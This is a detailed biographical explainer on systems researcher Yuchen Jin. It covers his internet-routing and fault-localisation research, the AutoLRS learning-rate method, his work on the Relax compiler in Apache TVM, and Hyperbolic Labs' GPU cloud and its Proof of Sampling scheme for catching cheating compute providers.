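# Yuchen Jin: his career from University of Washington systems research to Hyperbolic Labs and Databricks, and his X account

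## Who is Yuchen Jin, and what did he research for his doctorate?

Yuchen Jin is a computer systems researcher and engineer who earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2021, co-founded the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, and writes about AI on X as @Yuchenj_UW. He is not Bill Yuchen Lin, another AI researcher linked to the university. Although Jin is known mainly for AI, his doctoral research was about the internet. It examined which networks pay others to carry traffic and which network is at fault when a connection slows down.

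### Career in outline

Jin studied computer science at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, then moved to the University of Washington in Seattle to work under Arvind Krishnamurthy, a professor who works on computer networks and distributed systems. In his dissertation, *Systems for analyzing routing policies and localizing faults in the Internet* (2021), Jin looked back on five and a half years at the university, which puts his arrival around late 2015. During his doctorate he did three internships, split between Microsoft Research and the Chinese internet company ByteDance. In 2021 he joined OctoML, a company that made software for running AI models efficiently. By May 2024 he was chief technology officer of Hyperbolic, and by June 2026 his X profile listed Hyperbolic as a past job and Databricks, a data and AI company, as his current employer.

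The evidence for these facts varies. The university's computer science department, the Allen School, lists the doctorate, adviser, dissertation title and move to OctoML on its 2021 graduation site, and the dissertation's acknowledgments mention the internships. The sources for the Huazhong degree are two profiles: The Org's *Yuchen Jin*, a professional directory page, and Hyperbolic (2024), the company's introduction to its co-founder. Hyperbolic's account is also the source for a China National Scholarship and a first research paper at 22, while the source for the Databricks job is Jin's own X profile.

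His field, systems research, is the study of how to build fast and reliable computing infrastructure such as networks, compilers and clusters. In AI, much of that work involves making good use of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on data until it performs a task well, and inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. Open-weight models, which many sources call open-source, have trained numbers that anyone can download and run.

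### ProbLink: working out who pays whom

The internet is made of autonomous systems (ASes), which are networks each controlled by one operator, such as an internet provider or a university. By March 2021 there were more than 100,000. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which every announcement lists the ASes it has crossed.

Operators decide which announcements to pass on partly for financial reasons. A customer AS pays a provider AS to reach the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic for their own customers for free. An operator normally has no reason to carry traffic from one of its providers to another, since it would pay for the traffic and earn nothing. The resulting paths, which network researchers call valley-free, climb from customer to provider, cross at most one peering link, and then descend from provider to customer.

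Operators often keep these contracts confidential, but outsiders need to know about them to detect routing mistakes. On November 5, 2012, the provider Moratel, a peer of Google, mistakenly passed Google's routes up to its own provider. Moratel could not handle the resulting traffic, and Google's services went offline in parts of Asia for half an hour. Software can catch such a "route leak" by checking for paths with a valley in them, but this requires data on the type of each link.

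Researchers had been inferring the relationships from public BGP data since 2001. The leading method, AS-Rank, applies eleven steps in a fixed order, starting with a guess at the clique of giant networks that buy from no other network. Earlier validation had put its error rate as low as 1%. In *Stable and Practical AS Relationship Inference with ProbLink*, Jin, Scott and colleagues (2019) investigated why such an accurate method did so badly in use. When they fed AS-Rank's labels into a route-leak detector, only about a fifth of the alarms were real leaks, and the detector missed almost 80% of actual leaks.

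They concluded that the test was too easy. To show this, they wrote a deliberately crude algorithm, CoreToLeaf, which takes every path through a top-tier network, skips the next link, labels everything after that as provider-to-customer, and labels all remaining links as peering. On data from April 1, 2017, 98.9% of its provider-to-customer labels were correct, against 97.8% for AS-Rank. The reference labels used to check these results came from tags that some operators attach to their announcements. They covered about 26% of the visible links and were skewed towards the largest networks. Links between two networks with fewer than 100 neighbours each made up 16.1% of all links in 2016 but only 1.7% of those with reference labels.

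AS-Rank was also unstable, with an error rate that varied between 2.6% and 5.6% over thirty consecutive days in April 2016. Jin and colleagues traced this to how AS-Rank inferred the top clique. In one trial, they removed half of the observation points at random, and AS-Rank wrongly included a minor network in the clique. Because AS-Rank adds a network only if it connects to all existing members, it then added several other minor networks, which led to errors in the later labels.

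ProbLink drops the fixed order and weighs the evidence on each link again and again. It starts from rough labels, such as CoreToLeaf's, and looks at six features:

- the types of the links just before and after this one in observed paths
- neighbouring links that never come before it in any path
- the distance of each end from the top clique
- the number of vantage points that see the link (networks that volunteer their routing data to public collectors)
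- the number of internet exchanges the two networks have in common
- the number of private interconnection buildings they have in common

For each feature the program works out how often a given value turns up among links of each type. It then scores every possible type C with the naive Bayes rule:

P(C | f₁, …, f₆) ∝ P(C) × P(f₁ | C) × … × P(f₆ | C)

For each type C, the program multiplies the share of links that have that type by the chance of seeing each feature if the link were of that type. The highest-scoring type becomes the link's new label. The program then recomputes the frequencies and repeats until very few labels change, usually within four rounds.

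A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose ten or fewer vantage points see a link in the direction from network A to network B, and the two networks share an exchange or a building. Treat the three types as equally likely at the start and use only these two clues, with approximate proportions that Jin and colleagues measured:

| | A and B are peers | A is B's provider | A is B's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
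| Chance that ten or fewer vantage points see it | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a shared exchange or building | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.651 | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| Share of the total | 88% | under 1% | 12% |

Low visibility almost rules out A as the provider, but it cannot distinguish peering from the case where A is the customer. The shared building distinguishes these two cases. The full program would also multiply in the remaining features. For instance, if a path had already descended from a provider to a customer before reaching the link, that would count heavily against peering, but would not rule it out as a strict valley-free rule would.

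The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent once the type is known. Jin and colleagues concede that this is false for their features. They argue that the winning label is still usually right, but that the 88% should not be read as a confidence level. They also decided against training a classifier directly on the answer key, because it would have learned the key's bias.

Across snapshots from six years, ProbLink's average error was 1.2%, against 2.1% for AS-Rank. (The improvement is given as 1.6 times in the abstract and 1.7 times in the evaluation.) Over the thirty days of April 2016, the gap was wider, at 1.2% against 3.9%, and ProbLink's error never exceeded 1.4%. The leak detector improved far more. With ProbLink, 81.1% of its alarms were real, up from 19.8%, and it caught 76.2% of the leaks, up from 22.1%. Relationship labels affect one another, which helps explain the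 larger gain. The two methods disagree on fewer than 4% of links, but for more than 60% of the larger networks, their lists of downstream customers differ by at least a fifth.

I would not lean too hard on the 1.2%, though.

The error rate was measured against the same validation data, which covers some kinds of links better than others, so the error rate across the whole internet is unknown. The paper gives no ProbLink figure for links between small networks, which the data covers worst. Nearly one in five leak alarms was still false. Jin released the program and monthly lists of inferred relationships in a public code repository, *ProbLink*.

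### BlameIt: finding the network at fault

The other paper, *Zooming in on Wide-area Latencies to a Global Cloud Provider* (Jin, Renganathan and colleagues, 2019), came out of Microsoft and lists both Microsoft and the University of Washington as Jin's affiliations. It deals with slow connections to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's engineers can inspect their own machines but not the networks between those machines and the customer. When a connection slows down, they need to know whether to repair a server, switch to another carrier, or do nothing because the fault lies with the customer's internet provider. Before BlameIt, the diagnostic tool the paper describes, they investigated a handful of the previous day's incidents, often chosen unsystematically.

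BlameIt uses data that Azure already had. Most internet connections open with a short handshake, and Azure records the round-trip time of hundreds of billions of these handshakes a day. The study drew on a month of these records from 2018, several trillion in all. Using them is "passive" measurement because it adds no traffic. BlameIt groups the times by block of 256 neighbouring addresses, cloud location, device type (mobile or non-mobile) and five-minute window. A group counts as bad if its average exceeds Microsoft's target for the region.

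These totals alone cannot show which segment caused a delay, because the equations have no unique solution. If two cloud locations, each with its own middle route, serve k blocks of clients, there are 2k measured delays and only k + 4 unknowns. Even so, adding a millisecond to the cloud's share and subtracting one from the middle's leaves every total unchanged.

The team relied on two regularities instead. First, in 93% of the slowdowns they traced, a single segment of the path (cloud, middle or client) caused at least 80% of the extra delay. Second, one shared fault is more likely than many simultaneous ones, so if nearly everyone connecting to a location is slow, the location is probably at fault. BlameIt therefore checks the segments in order.

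1. It takes all the groups that connect to the same cloud location. If at least 80% are slower than is usual for that location, it assigns the fault to the cloud.
2. Otherwise it takes all the groups whose traffic crosses the same set of intermediate ASes. If at least 80% are slower than is usual for that route, it assigns the fault to the middle.
3. Otherwise it checks whether the same clients got good times from another cloud location. If they did, it marks the case as ambiguous. If not, it assigns the fault to the client's network.

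"Usual" here means the median of the past 14 days. If five or fewer groups are available for the cloud or middle test, BlameIt reports insufficient data.

The order of the search matters. In one Australian incident, overloaded Azure servers raised the median round-trip time from 25 to 82 milliseconds. Many clients on the same routes slowed down together, so starting with the middle could easily have suggested that the carriers were at fault. Starting with the cloud correctly traced the delay to Azure.

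BlameIt sends active probes only when its verdict is "middle", which may cover several networks, because "cloud" or "client" already identifies the network at fault. The probes are traceroutes, test packets that reveal the routers along a path and the time taken to reach each one. Azure limits how many can leave each location, so BlameIt ranks the faults by how long they are likely to last multiplied by how many clients they are likely to affect. Over 60% of slowdowns end within five minutes, and a probe sent after one has ended is wasted. Just 5% of middle faults account for more than 83% of the total impact.

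Each probe needs an earlier one for comparison. In an example modelled on an investigation in India, a traceroute from before the fault reached the four networks on the path in 4, 6, 8 and 9 milliseconds. During the slowdown, the times were 4, 60, 62 and 64 milliseconds. The second network's contribution rose from 2 milliseconds to 56, so the fault was in that network.

BlameIt achieves the 72-fold reduction in probing by collecting those earlier measurements only once every twelve hours on each route, with extra probes when a route changes. The comparison scheme probes every ten minutes, and Azure would have had to send nearly 200 million traceroutes a day to cover every route that often. BlameIt still reached 93% accuracy with its less frequent probes.

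Microsoft Research's *Who's to blame?*, a public account of the project, reported a more favorable result: BlameIt's verdicts matched the engineers' reports in all 88 incidents that had one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had drawn its two regularities from 88 manually investigated incidents, apparently the same ones, and at least two of the cases happened before BlameIt was in use. A separate check against traceroutes sent every minute is more informative, though it covered only three locations on the US east coast for one day. BlameIt's verdicts matched the traceroutes almost perfectly on nearly 88% of 1,000 routes.

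Azure had been running the passive part of BlameIt in production since November 2017 and was beginning to roll out the active part widely when the paper appeared in August 2019. BlameIt ran every 15 minutes and automatically opened tickets for the few faults that mattered most.

### The dissertation and the company profile

These two projects make up the dissertation, with two chapters on ProbLink and its applications and one on BlameIt. Jin uses them to support the claim that practical systems can help internet and cloud providers understand routing policies and locate faults. His proposed future work was also on networks. He suggested steering corporate traffic onto faster routes and building traceroutes that measure a path in both directions. The dissertation uses machine learning as a tool, in ProbLink's naive Bayes rule and in the decision trees that helped pick out hard links. *AutoLRS*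 (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which has two ByteDance researchers among its co-authors, presents a method for training neural networks, but it is not a chapter of the thesis.

Hyperbolic's profile instead presents Jin's doctorate as preparation for work on AI infrastructure, under a heading in which he "dives headfirst into AI". It does not name ProbLink or BlameIt, but it lists computer networks among his areas of expertise, and its statement that he wrote code for infrastructure deployed in Azure fits BlameIt well. Its statement that he worked with two groups building "AI models and systems" for Azure fits the papers less well, since the Microsoft project they describe is a tool for diagnosing slow connections. An older copy of the profile made a larger claim about his later work, crediting him with "building Apache TVM", an open-source compiler that translates machine-learning models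 into efficient code for particular chips. The fuller account credits him with leading one project within TVM.

Jin was interested in AI before Hyperbolic. In his acknowledgments, he thanked Krishnamurthy for supporting him even when his interest "shifted from computer networks to neural networks", and he credited an internship mentor, Chang Lan, with making him more interested in machine-learning systems.

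## How did he move from computer networks to machine-learning systems?

Jin moved into machine-learning systems through a paper on training and then a job working on compilers. In 2021 he was first author of AutoLRS, a method for setting the learning rate, one of the most important numbers in neural-network training. He then joined OctoML as an "MLSys (machine-learning systems) Engineer", where he worked on Relax, a project within the Apache TVM compiler. He wrote on the University of Washington's graduation site that he would "continue to work on MLSys" there. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, links the @Yuchenj_UW handle to the AutoLRS and Relax papers.

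### AutoLRS: setting the learning rate during training

A neural network learns through many small corrections. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error (the "loss") and computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's numbers changed slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the correction:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

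If η is too large, the loss can swing up and down or grow without limit, and if it is too small, training takes much longer than necessary. The best value also changes during training, so engineers use a schedule, which often raises the rate during a short warm-up and then lowers it. Finding a good schedule usually took trial and error, and each trial could mean a full training run. Optimizers that adapt the rate automatically, such as Adam, did not remove the problem. In the AutoLRS paper, Jin and colleagues report that Adam's default rate works poorly for both language models they tested.

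AutoLRS chooses the rate while training is under way. It divides training into stages, the first of which lasts 1,000 steps, and at the start of each stage it searches for a good rate:

1. It saves a copy of the model.
2. It trains with one candidate rate for a tenth of the stage, such as 100 steps, and records the loss.
3. It fits the curve L(t) = a·exp(bt) + c, with b negative, to those losses and extends the curve to the end of the stage.
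4. It restores the saved copy and repeats steps 2 and 3 with another candidate.
5. After ten candidates, it trains for the full stage with the rate that has the lowest predicted loss.

The forecast matters because the rate that is ahead after 100 steps may not be the best one after 1,000. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Learning rate | Fitted curve | Loss at start | Loss after 100 steps | Forecast after 1,000 steps |
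|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | exp(−0.01t) + 2 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2·exp(−0.002t) + 1 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 1.27 |

The higher rate gives faster progress at first but levels off at a loss of 2. AutoLRS would prefer the lower one.

To decide which candidate to try next, the program uses Bayesian optimization, a way of finding the lowest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. From the results so far, it estimates a predicted loss μ(η) for every possible rate, along with an uncertainty σ(η). The next candidate is the rate with the lowest value of

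μ(η) − κσ(η)

Subtracting the uncertainty favors rates far from any already tested, since they might turn out much better than predicted. Jin and colleagues set the weight on uncertainty, κ, to 1,000. Suppose one rate has a predicted loss of 1.30 and an uncertainty of 0.0001, while another has 1.50 and 0.0005. Their scores are 1.30 − 0.10 = 1.20 and 1.50 − 0.50 = 1.00, so the program tries the second, even though its predicted loss is higher. After the search, the program picks the rate for the full stage by predicted loss alone.

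The team tested AutoLRS on three well-known models, using the schedule from each model's original paper as the main baseline:

| Model | Task | Original schedule | AutoLRS | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classifying images | 90 passes through the data | 74 passes | 1.22× |
| Transformer | Translating English to German | 98,000 steps | 69,000 steps | 1.43× |
| BERT | Learning from unlabelled text | 250,000 steps | 166,000 steps | 1.5× |

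On ResNet-50 and Transformer, both schedules reached the same score, so the comparison is straightforward. The comparison is a little less direct on BERT, because the team trained with batches four times the original size and had to rescale the published schedule to match. BERT trained with AutoLRS did better on three of four language tests and slightly worse on the fourth.

The team also tuned two cyclical schedules, CLR and SGDR, with at least ten trials of each per model. On average, AutoLRS was 1.29 times as fast as CLR and 1.34 times as fast as SGDR, but the best CLR schedule was faster than AutoLRS on ResNet-50, finishing in 70 passes through the training data.

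These speedups exclude the steps spent on the search. Testing ten candidates for a tenth of a stage each takes as many steps as the stage itself, so the search slightly more than doubles the total. For BERT, the first run takes at least 332,000 steps, compared with 250,000 using the published schedule. AutoLRS therefore saves computing mainly when nobody has a good schedule yet and the alternative is a long series of trial runs, or when someone reuses the schedule it finds.

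ByteDance and a supercomputing laboratory at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, supplied the computer time. Hyperbolic says that Jin developed AutoLRS at ByteDance's AI Lab and that it significantly sped up the company's training. The paper's experiments cannot confirm that speedup because they use public models and datasets. According to his profile on The Org, Jin worked at ByteDance on speeding up training across many machines for several models the company used, but the profile does not name AutoLRS.

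### OctoML and machine-learning compilers

OctoML spun out of the same university in 2019 under Luis Ceze, a computer science professor there, to help companies run models on different kinds of hardware (GeekWire, *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI*, 2024). Its founders had helped create TVM, which began as a university research project, and BigDATAwire (2024) describes commercializing TVM as the company's original purpose. OctoML renamed itself OctoAI in 2024, and Nvidia bought it later that year for a reported $165 million, or possibly more than $250 million with incentives for staff to stay. Jin had already left. *Relax* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the compiler work he did at OctoML, lists him under Hyperbolic Labs.

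Researchers write a model as a series of mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices. An Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU and a phone need different code to run those operations quickly. Chip companies write libraries of fast routines by hand, but these generally work only on their own products. A machine-learning compiler generates much of the code automatically. It translates the model into an intermediate representation, a description that does not depend on the chip, then improves that description and turns it into code for a particular device.

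One common improvement is fusion, which combines neighbouring operations so the chip does not have to write a result to memory and immediately read it back. Another is memory planning, which determines in advance which results can share storage.

Both are easier when every array of numbers has a fixed size. An image model might always take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A language model has to handle prompts of any length, and its stored data about earlier text grows with each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Relay, TVM's main representation since 2018, could only represent such a size as "?". If two of these sizes were always equal, both became "?" and that useful information was lost.

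### How Relax handles unknown sizes

Relax, short for "Relay Next", gives each unknown size a name and does algebra with it. In a 2022 design post, also titled *Relax*, Jiang, Jin and Kutnick described a program that flattens m color images, each 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, into one long list. Relay records the list's length as "?", while Relax records it as m × 224 × 224 × 3.

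Lai and colleagues give an example that shows why this helps with memory. Suppose a program takes an array with 2 rows and n columns. It applies the exponential function, swaps rows and columns, replaces negative numbers with zero, and swaps rows and columns back:

| Operation | Shape of result | Numbers to store | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 × n | 2n | A |
| Swap rows and columns | n × 2 | 2n | B |
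| Replace negatives with zero | n × 2 | 2n | A |
| Swap back | 2 × n | 2n | B |

All four results hold 2n numbers, whatever n is. By the third operation the program no longer uses the first result, so it can reuse block A, and the fourth operation can likewise reuse block B. The compiler can prove this before the program runs and reserve two blocks instead of four. With "?" in place of n, the compiler could not prove that the results would fit and would have to allocate memory later. If n has a known maximum, such as the longest text a language model accepts, Relax can reserve all the memory in advance.

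Some sizes depend on the data itself, such as the length of a list after a program removes its duplicates. Relax can introduce a new symbol for that length and add a check that stops the program if the actual size breaks a stated constraint.

The paper's other main idea is to let a compiler translate a model one part at a time. Most compilers first describe the model as a graph of whole operations, then translate the entire graph in a single pass into the loops that carry out each operation. After that, the compiler cannot easily use information about the loops to change the graph. Relax keeps the graph, the loops and calls to outside libraries in one program, so the compiler can translate part of it and use the result to revise the graph.

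This helps with compressed models. To fit a model on a phone, engineers may store each of its numbers in 4 bits and decode them just before use. The decoding may exist only as custom loops, with no matching operation in the graph. Relax analyzes those loops and fuses them with the matrix multiplication that follows, which avoids writing a full-size copy of the decoded numbers to memory. In the language-model tests, Relax also used its own generated code for matrix multiplication on single sequences and chip-specific libraries for larger batches.

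### How well did it work?

The ASPLOS 2025 version of the paper, written for a computer systems conference, compares Relax with several popular programs for running language models. The tests on the three computer GPUs used models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the phone test used compressed models.

| Hardware | Main comparison | Result for Relax |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp | Up to 27% less time per token |
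| AMD Radeon 7900 XTX | The same programs, where they worked | Up to 1.5 times as fast with one sequence at a time |
| Apple M2 Ultra | Mainly llama.cpp | Similar speed |
| Samsung phone | llama.cpp | Up to 55% more tokens per second |

These are best cases, and the paper's general claim is only that Relax is competitive. In the phone test, llama.cpp ran only on the main processor because it lacked code for Android GPUs, while Relax generated code for the GPU. That is a real advantage of a compiler, but it does not show that Relax would be 55% faster on the same processor.

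The range of devices Relax supports is more impressive than its speed on any one of them. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3 8B at 14 tokens per second on a Steam Deck, a handheld games console, and at 37.8 in a web browser on an Apple laptop. On an iPhone 14 Pro, it ran the slightly smaller Llama 2 7B at 5.1 tokens per second. Lai and colleagues knew of no earlier system that used the GPU to run language models on these platforms.

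In one test, memory planning also cut the space needed for temporary results during text generation from 150 to 88.2 mebibytes. That saving is small compared with the roughly 16 gigabytes the uncompressed model occupies. But on small devices even a modest overrun can stop a model from running, and the paper reports that some of these models would not have run without the planning.

### Did Jin lead Relax?

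In its profile of Jin, Hyperbolic says he "Led Relax" and assembled a team of six engineers at OctoAI. Hyperbolic earlier wrote that he "led" the wider project's open-source community, which had members from Amazon's cloud division, Qualcomm and several universities, but later changed this to "helped lead".

Jin is ninth of the paper's 19 authors, and four others share equal credit at the front. But author order is a poor guide to who ran a software project the year before, and Jin had moved to Hyperbolic by the time the paper appeared.

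He has a larger role in the project's own records. Apache TVM's *[RFC] Relay Next Roadmap* lists him as one of five maintainers of the plan for Relax. He and two others wrote the 2022 design post "on behalf of many" contributors. Notes from a community meeting on April 20, 2022, show that Jin answered almost all the questions about Relax, from how it represented shapes to when it would join the main version of TVM. He said it would join in the third quarter of 2022.

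It took much longer. That summer Jin formally proposed adding Relax to TVM, in *[RFC] Relax Upstreaming*, and participants soon disagreed about whether TVM needed a second representation. A reviewer, leandron, worried about maintaining both and asked why the developers could not improve Relay step by step. Another contributor argued that Relay could already mix levels to some extent. Relax's supporters replied that changing Relay would require new program structures and rewriting most of its existing optimizations. Jin, posting as YuchenJin, argued that adding symbolic sizes to Relay would amount to switching to Relax all at once, rather than gradually as the critics wanted.

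Jin's proposal lowered the immediate risk by keeping Relax optional and leaving existing users unaffected, but it did not settle how long the project would have to support two systems. To break the deadlock, Tianqi Chen, a co-founder of OctoML and a member of TVM's management committee, suggested in January 2023 that developers build Relax in a separate branch of the code. The case for Relax grew stronger as language models spread, and in September 2023 one member complained that TVM could not support them well without that branch. Apache TVM made the branch its main version in January 2024. Chen closed Jin's original proposal the same month, after another contributor noted that Relax was now in TVM.

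So "helped lead" is a fair description, but "led" is too strong if it implies he was the sole leader. Jin was one of the project's main organizers and its most visible spokesman in 2022, while Chen was central to getting it adopted. The detail about a team of six rests on Hyperbolic's account, because the public discussions show who wrote and argued for the code but not who managed whom at OctoML.

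Relax has remained in use. The Apache TVM documentation page *Graph Abstraction for ML Models* describes it as TVM's way of representing models, and the maintainers later announced on the TVM forum that they would gradually retire older components. The Chinese chip company MetaX has extended a version of TVM that includes Relax so that it can run models on MetaX's own GPUs.

### Why many kinds of chip mattered

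One aim of the Relax roadmap was to spare developers from writing different code for each type of processor. Jin came to appreciate the commercial value of this at Hyperbolic, where he and his colleagues were struggling to get affordable GPUs. He told the company's profile writer that he had accepted dependence on Nvidia as unavoidable until he read a post from the TVM community and OctoAI about running Llama 2 on a consumer AMD card, at lower cost and with similar performance. He called it "a eureka moment". If software could make such cards useful for AI, a cloud company could use hardware that other people already owned instead of relying only on expensive data-center chips.

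## What did he help build at Hyperbolic Labs, and where did he go next?

In 2022, the same year he argued for Relax in TVM's public forums, Jin founded Hyperbolic with Jasper Zhang, a mathematician. Zhang became chief executive and Jin chief technology officer. They wanted to ease the GPU shortage by renting out hardware that other people already owned. The company started as a decentralized network with plans for its own blockchain and later became a more conventional cloud provider.

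### Founding and funding

Zhang had a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley and had worked in quantitative finance at Citadel Securities. Variant, a venture capital firm that invested in Hyperbolic, described him as the founder who understood cryptocurrency and verification, and Jin as the one who understood machine learning and distributed systems. In *From the CTO*, a December 2024 post on the company's blog, Jin similarly wrote that Zhang's mathematics helped the company check that other people's machines were working as claimed, while Jin himself brought experience in AI and distributed systems.

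Jin wrote that a lack of GPUs had held back his AI research during his doctorate and at Microsoft Research, and that some colleagues had abandoned projects for the same reason. This account fits AutoLRS, which ran on machines from ByteDance and KAUST, better than it fits his published Microsoft work, which was about slow internet connections. McGrath (2024) reported in the Fortune article *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round* that the founders also had many friends who could not get enough GPUs. Zhang told her that a Mac used eight hours a day sits idle for the other sixteen.

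The company raised money three times:

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | November 2022 | $725,000 | No lead named; Chapter One and Samsung Next took part |
| Seed | Mid-2024 | $7 million | Polychain Capital and Lightspeed Faction |
| Series A | December 2024 | $12 million | Variant and Polychain Capital |

These add up to $19.7 million, which Hyperbolic (2024) rounded to $20 million when it announced the last round. The Block's *Variant and Polychain Capital lead $12 million Series A* (2024) dates the seed round to June, but CoinDesk (2024) reported it on July 30. Variant and Polychain both specialize in cryptocurrency companies, and CoinDesk described Hyperbolic's cloud as "blockchain-based".

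### GPU rental and inference

Hyperbolic's first product was an inference service. Developers sent requests to an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B or the image generator Stable Diffusion, and received the output without setting up a GPU themselves. The second was a GPU marketplace, where customers rented a machine and ran their own software on it. The marketplace had a waitlist at the time of the seed round. It opened to everyone on December 10, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hyperbolic launches cloud-hosted GPU marketplace after raising $12M in funding* (2024).

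Both products relied on software called Hyper-dOS. When the owner of a spare machine installed it, the machine joined the network as part of a "planet", Hyperbolic's name for a group of machines controlled by a central "sun" cluster. Marketplace customers could compare machines by location and specifications, then connect to the one they chose. For inference, the network assigned each request to an available machine powerful enough to run the model.

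The machines had different kinds of chips, so the inference service needed a machine-learning compiler. Hyperbolic said in its account of the seed round that its compiler software worked on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The company does not say who built which part, but the compiler was the part closest to Jin's work on Relax.

Jin reported one measurement of its speed. Running Llama 3 8B on an AMD MI250, a data-center chip, Hyperbolic's software produced 145% more output tokens than the serving program vLLM, or 2.45 times as many. This is a much larger gain than the Relax paper reported on a different AMD card. Jin did not give the version of vLLM or the number of simultaneous requests, and either could change the result considerably.

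In December 2024, Hyperbolic also said that renters saved up to 75%, and that its inference service had 40,000 developers and processed more than a billion tokens a day. A billion tokens a day is about 11,600 a second, or an average of 25,000 a day for each developer.

### Proof of Sampling: catching dishonest machines

Customers who run inference on a stranger's machine have to trust its owner. A customer might pay for an answer from Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The owner could instead run the 13-billion-parameter version, which needs much less computing, and keep the savings. The answer would still be fluent, so the customer might not notice.

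In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) proposed a way to make this kind of cheating unprofitable. They first considered two existing approaches, one of which attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer. Generating a proof took about 16 minutes for a model with one million parameters. They expected it to take days or weeks for Llama 2 70B, but it would take more than two years if the time grew in proportion to the model's size.

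The other approach accepts answers unless someone challenges them. But checking costs money, so when cheating is rare, nobody has much reason to check, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. In Zhang and Wang's example, 0.98% of answers are fraudulent and go undetected, so a customer who makes 50 requests a day would receive one such answer about every two days.

Under Proof of Sampling, the network itself decides when to check, and it does so at random:

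1. The customer sends a request to a randomly chosen server, which returns a signed answer with a hash, a short code computed from the answer.
2. With probability p, the network picks a second server at random, and the customer sends it the same request.
3. If the two hashes match, both servers receive their reward.
4. If they differ, the other servers vote on who cheated. A verdict needs a two-thirds majority, and the cheater pays a penalty.

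The checking rate p has to be high enough to make cheating a losing bet. Let C be the cost of running the model, R the reward and S the penalty. A server that skips the work saves C. If an independent server checks it, it loses the reward and pays the penalty, a total of R + S. But the cheater may control a fraction r of the network, and one of its own servers would not report it. The chance that an independent server checks the answer is therefore p(1 − r), and honesty pays better when

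p(1 − r)(R + S) > C, or p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

Suppose a job costs $1 to run, the reward is $1.20, the penalty is $150 and the cheater controls 10% of the network. Zhang and Wang use these proportions.

| Share of jobs checked | Saved by cheating | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.00 | $0.68 |
| 0.735% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.36 |

Cheating becomes unprofitable once the network checks more than 0.735% of jobs, or about one in 136. The rate can be this low only because the penalty is 150 times the cost of the job. With a $10 penalty, the network would have to check about one job in ten.

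The argument also works only if honest servers give identical answers. But different GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, and language models often choose words partly at random. Zhang and Wang solve this by giving both servers the same random seed and doing the arithmetic identically on every machine. This arithmetic would probably slow the GPUs down, since it bypasses the fast arithmetic built into them.

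A more serious weakness is the assumption that two cheaters never give the same answer unless they collude. If two servers independently replace Llama 2 70B with the same 13B model and use the same seed, their answers will match and both will get paid. Once most servers do this, switching to the honest model only raises a server's costs. Honesty is therefore not the only stable outcome in the paper's own example, contrary to the paper's claim.

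In Hyperbolic's later description, the system largely avoids this problem by having "trusted validator nodes" repeat the work. It also checks new machines more often than those with a good record. Customers have to trust whoever runs the validators, which makes the system less decentralized.

Zhang wrote the paper, under his given name Yue, with Shouqiao Wang, who was affiliated with both Hyperbolic and Columbia University. Hyperbolic credits Zhang and researchers from UC Berkeley and Columbia with developing the method. Jin was not an author, but he promoted the method, calling it "the new gold standard" for checking decentralized computing.

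### What happened to the blockchain?

In December 2024, Hyperbolic planned to launch its own blockchain and token in 2025. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and the token would be a digital currency that people could trade on it. McGrath reported that customers would use the token to rent GPUs and that the GPUs' owners would be paid in it.

Neither the blockchain nor the token appears to have launched. AI Engineer's *Hyperbolic*, a company profile checked in August 2026, covers the company's products and funding without mentioning either. Hyperbolic seems to have dropped the plan without saying so.

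The company also rewrote its old posts when it moved them from hyperbolic.xyz to hyperbolic.ai. The new version of the Series A announcement, still under the name of Hyperbolic (2024) and the date December 10, 2024, leaves out the blockchain. Hyperbolic made similar changes to Jin's post:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the announcement | Hire staff and launch a blockchain in 2025 | Hire staff |
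| Zhang's quotation in the announcement | Building an "AI Rainforest" | Building "the Open-Access AI Cloud" |
| GPU supply in Jin's post | Anyone with a GPU can contribute | No mention of outside contributors |
| Checking machines in Jin's post | Proof of Sampling and monitoring | Monitoring only |
| Shared vision in Jin's post | Collective governance of AI | Easier access to computing and models |

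The new announcement changes Zhang's quotation, so it is unreliable as a record of 2024. The Block published the "AI Rainforest" version at the time, so the newer wording is not what Zhang gave the press that day. It is also unclear whether Jin approved the changes to his post, which is still in the first person.

The rewriting was incomplete. The new announcement still quotes an investor praising Hyperbolic's approach to "decentralized GPU networks", and the rewritten seed-round post still describes Proof of Sampling. Open access was not entirely new, since SiliconANGLE had called the company an "open access compute cloud" in December 2024.

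Zhang explained part of the change in an undated post about the move to the new website. Hyperbolic had begun with "spot" GPUs, which were cheap but less reliable. Zhang said it could offer an Nvidia H100 for $0.99 an hour, compared with more than $9 at Amazon's cloud division. But many companies would not risk an expensive training run on a provider they had never heard of, so Hyperbolic spent four months working on reliability and scale. It then introduced on-demand H100s at $1.49 an hour and reserved clusters for long projects, with a promise of 99.5% uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month.

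Proof of Sampling could do little to help these customers. It works when a second server can easily repeat a short, known calculation, such as a model's answer to one prompt. Repeating a long training run would double the cost, and the customer would have to share its code and data with the second server. A penalty also would not help much if a machine failed halfway through the run.

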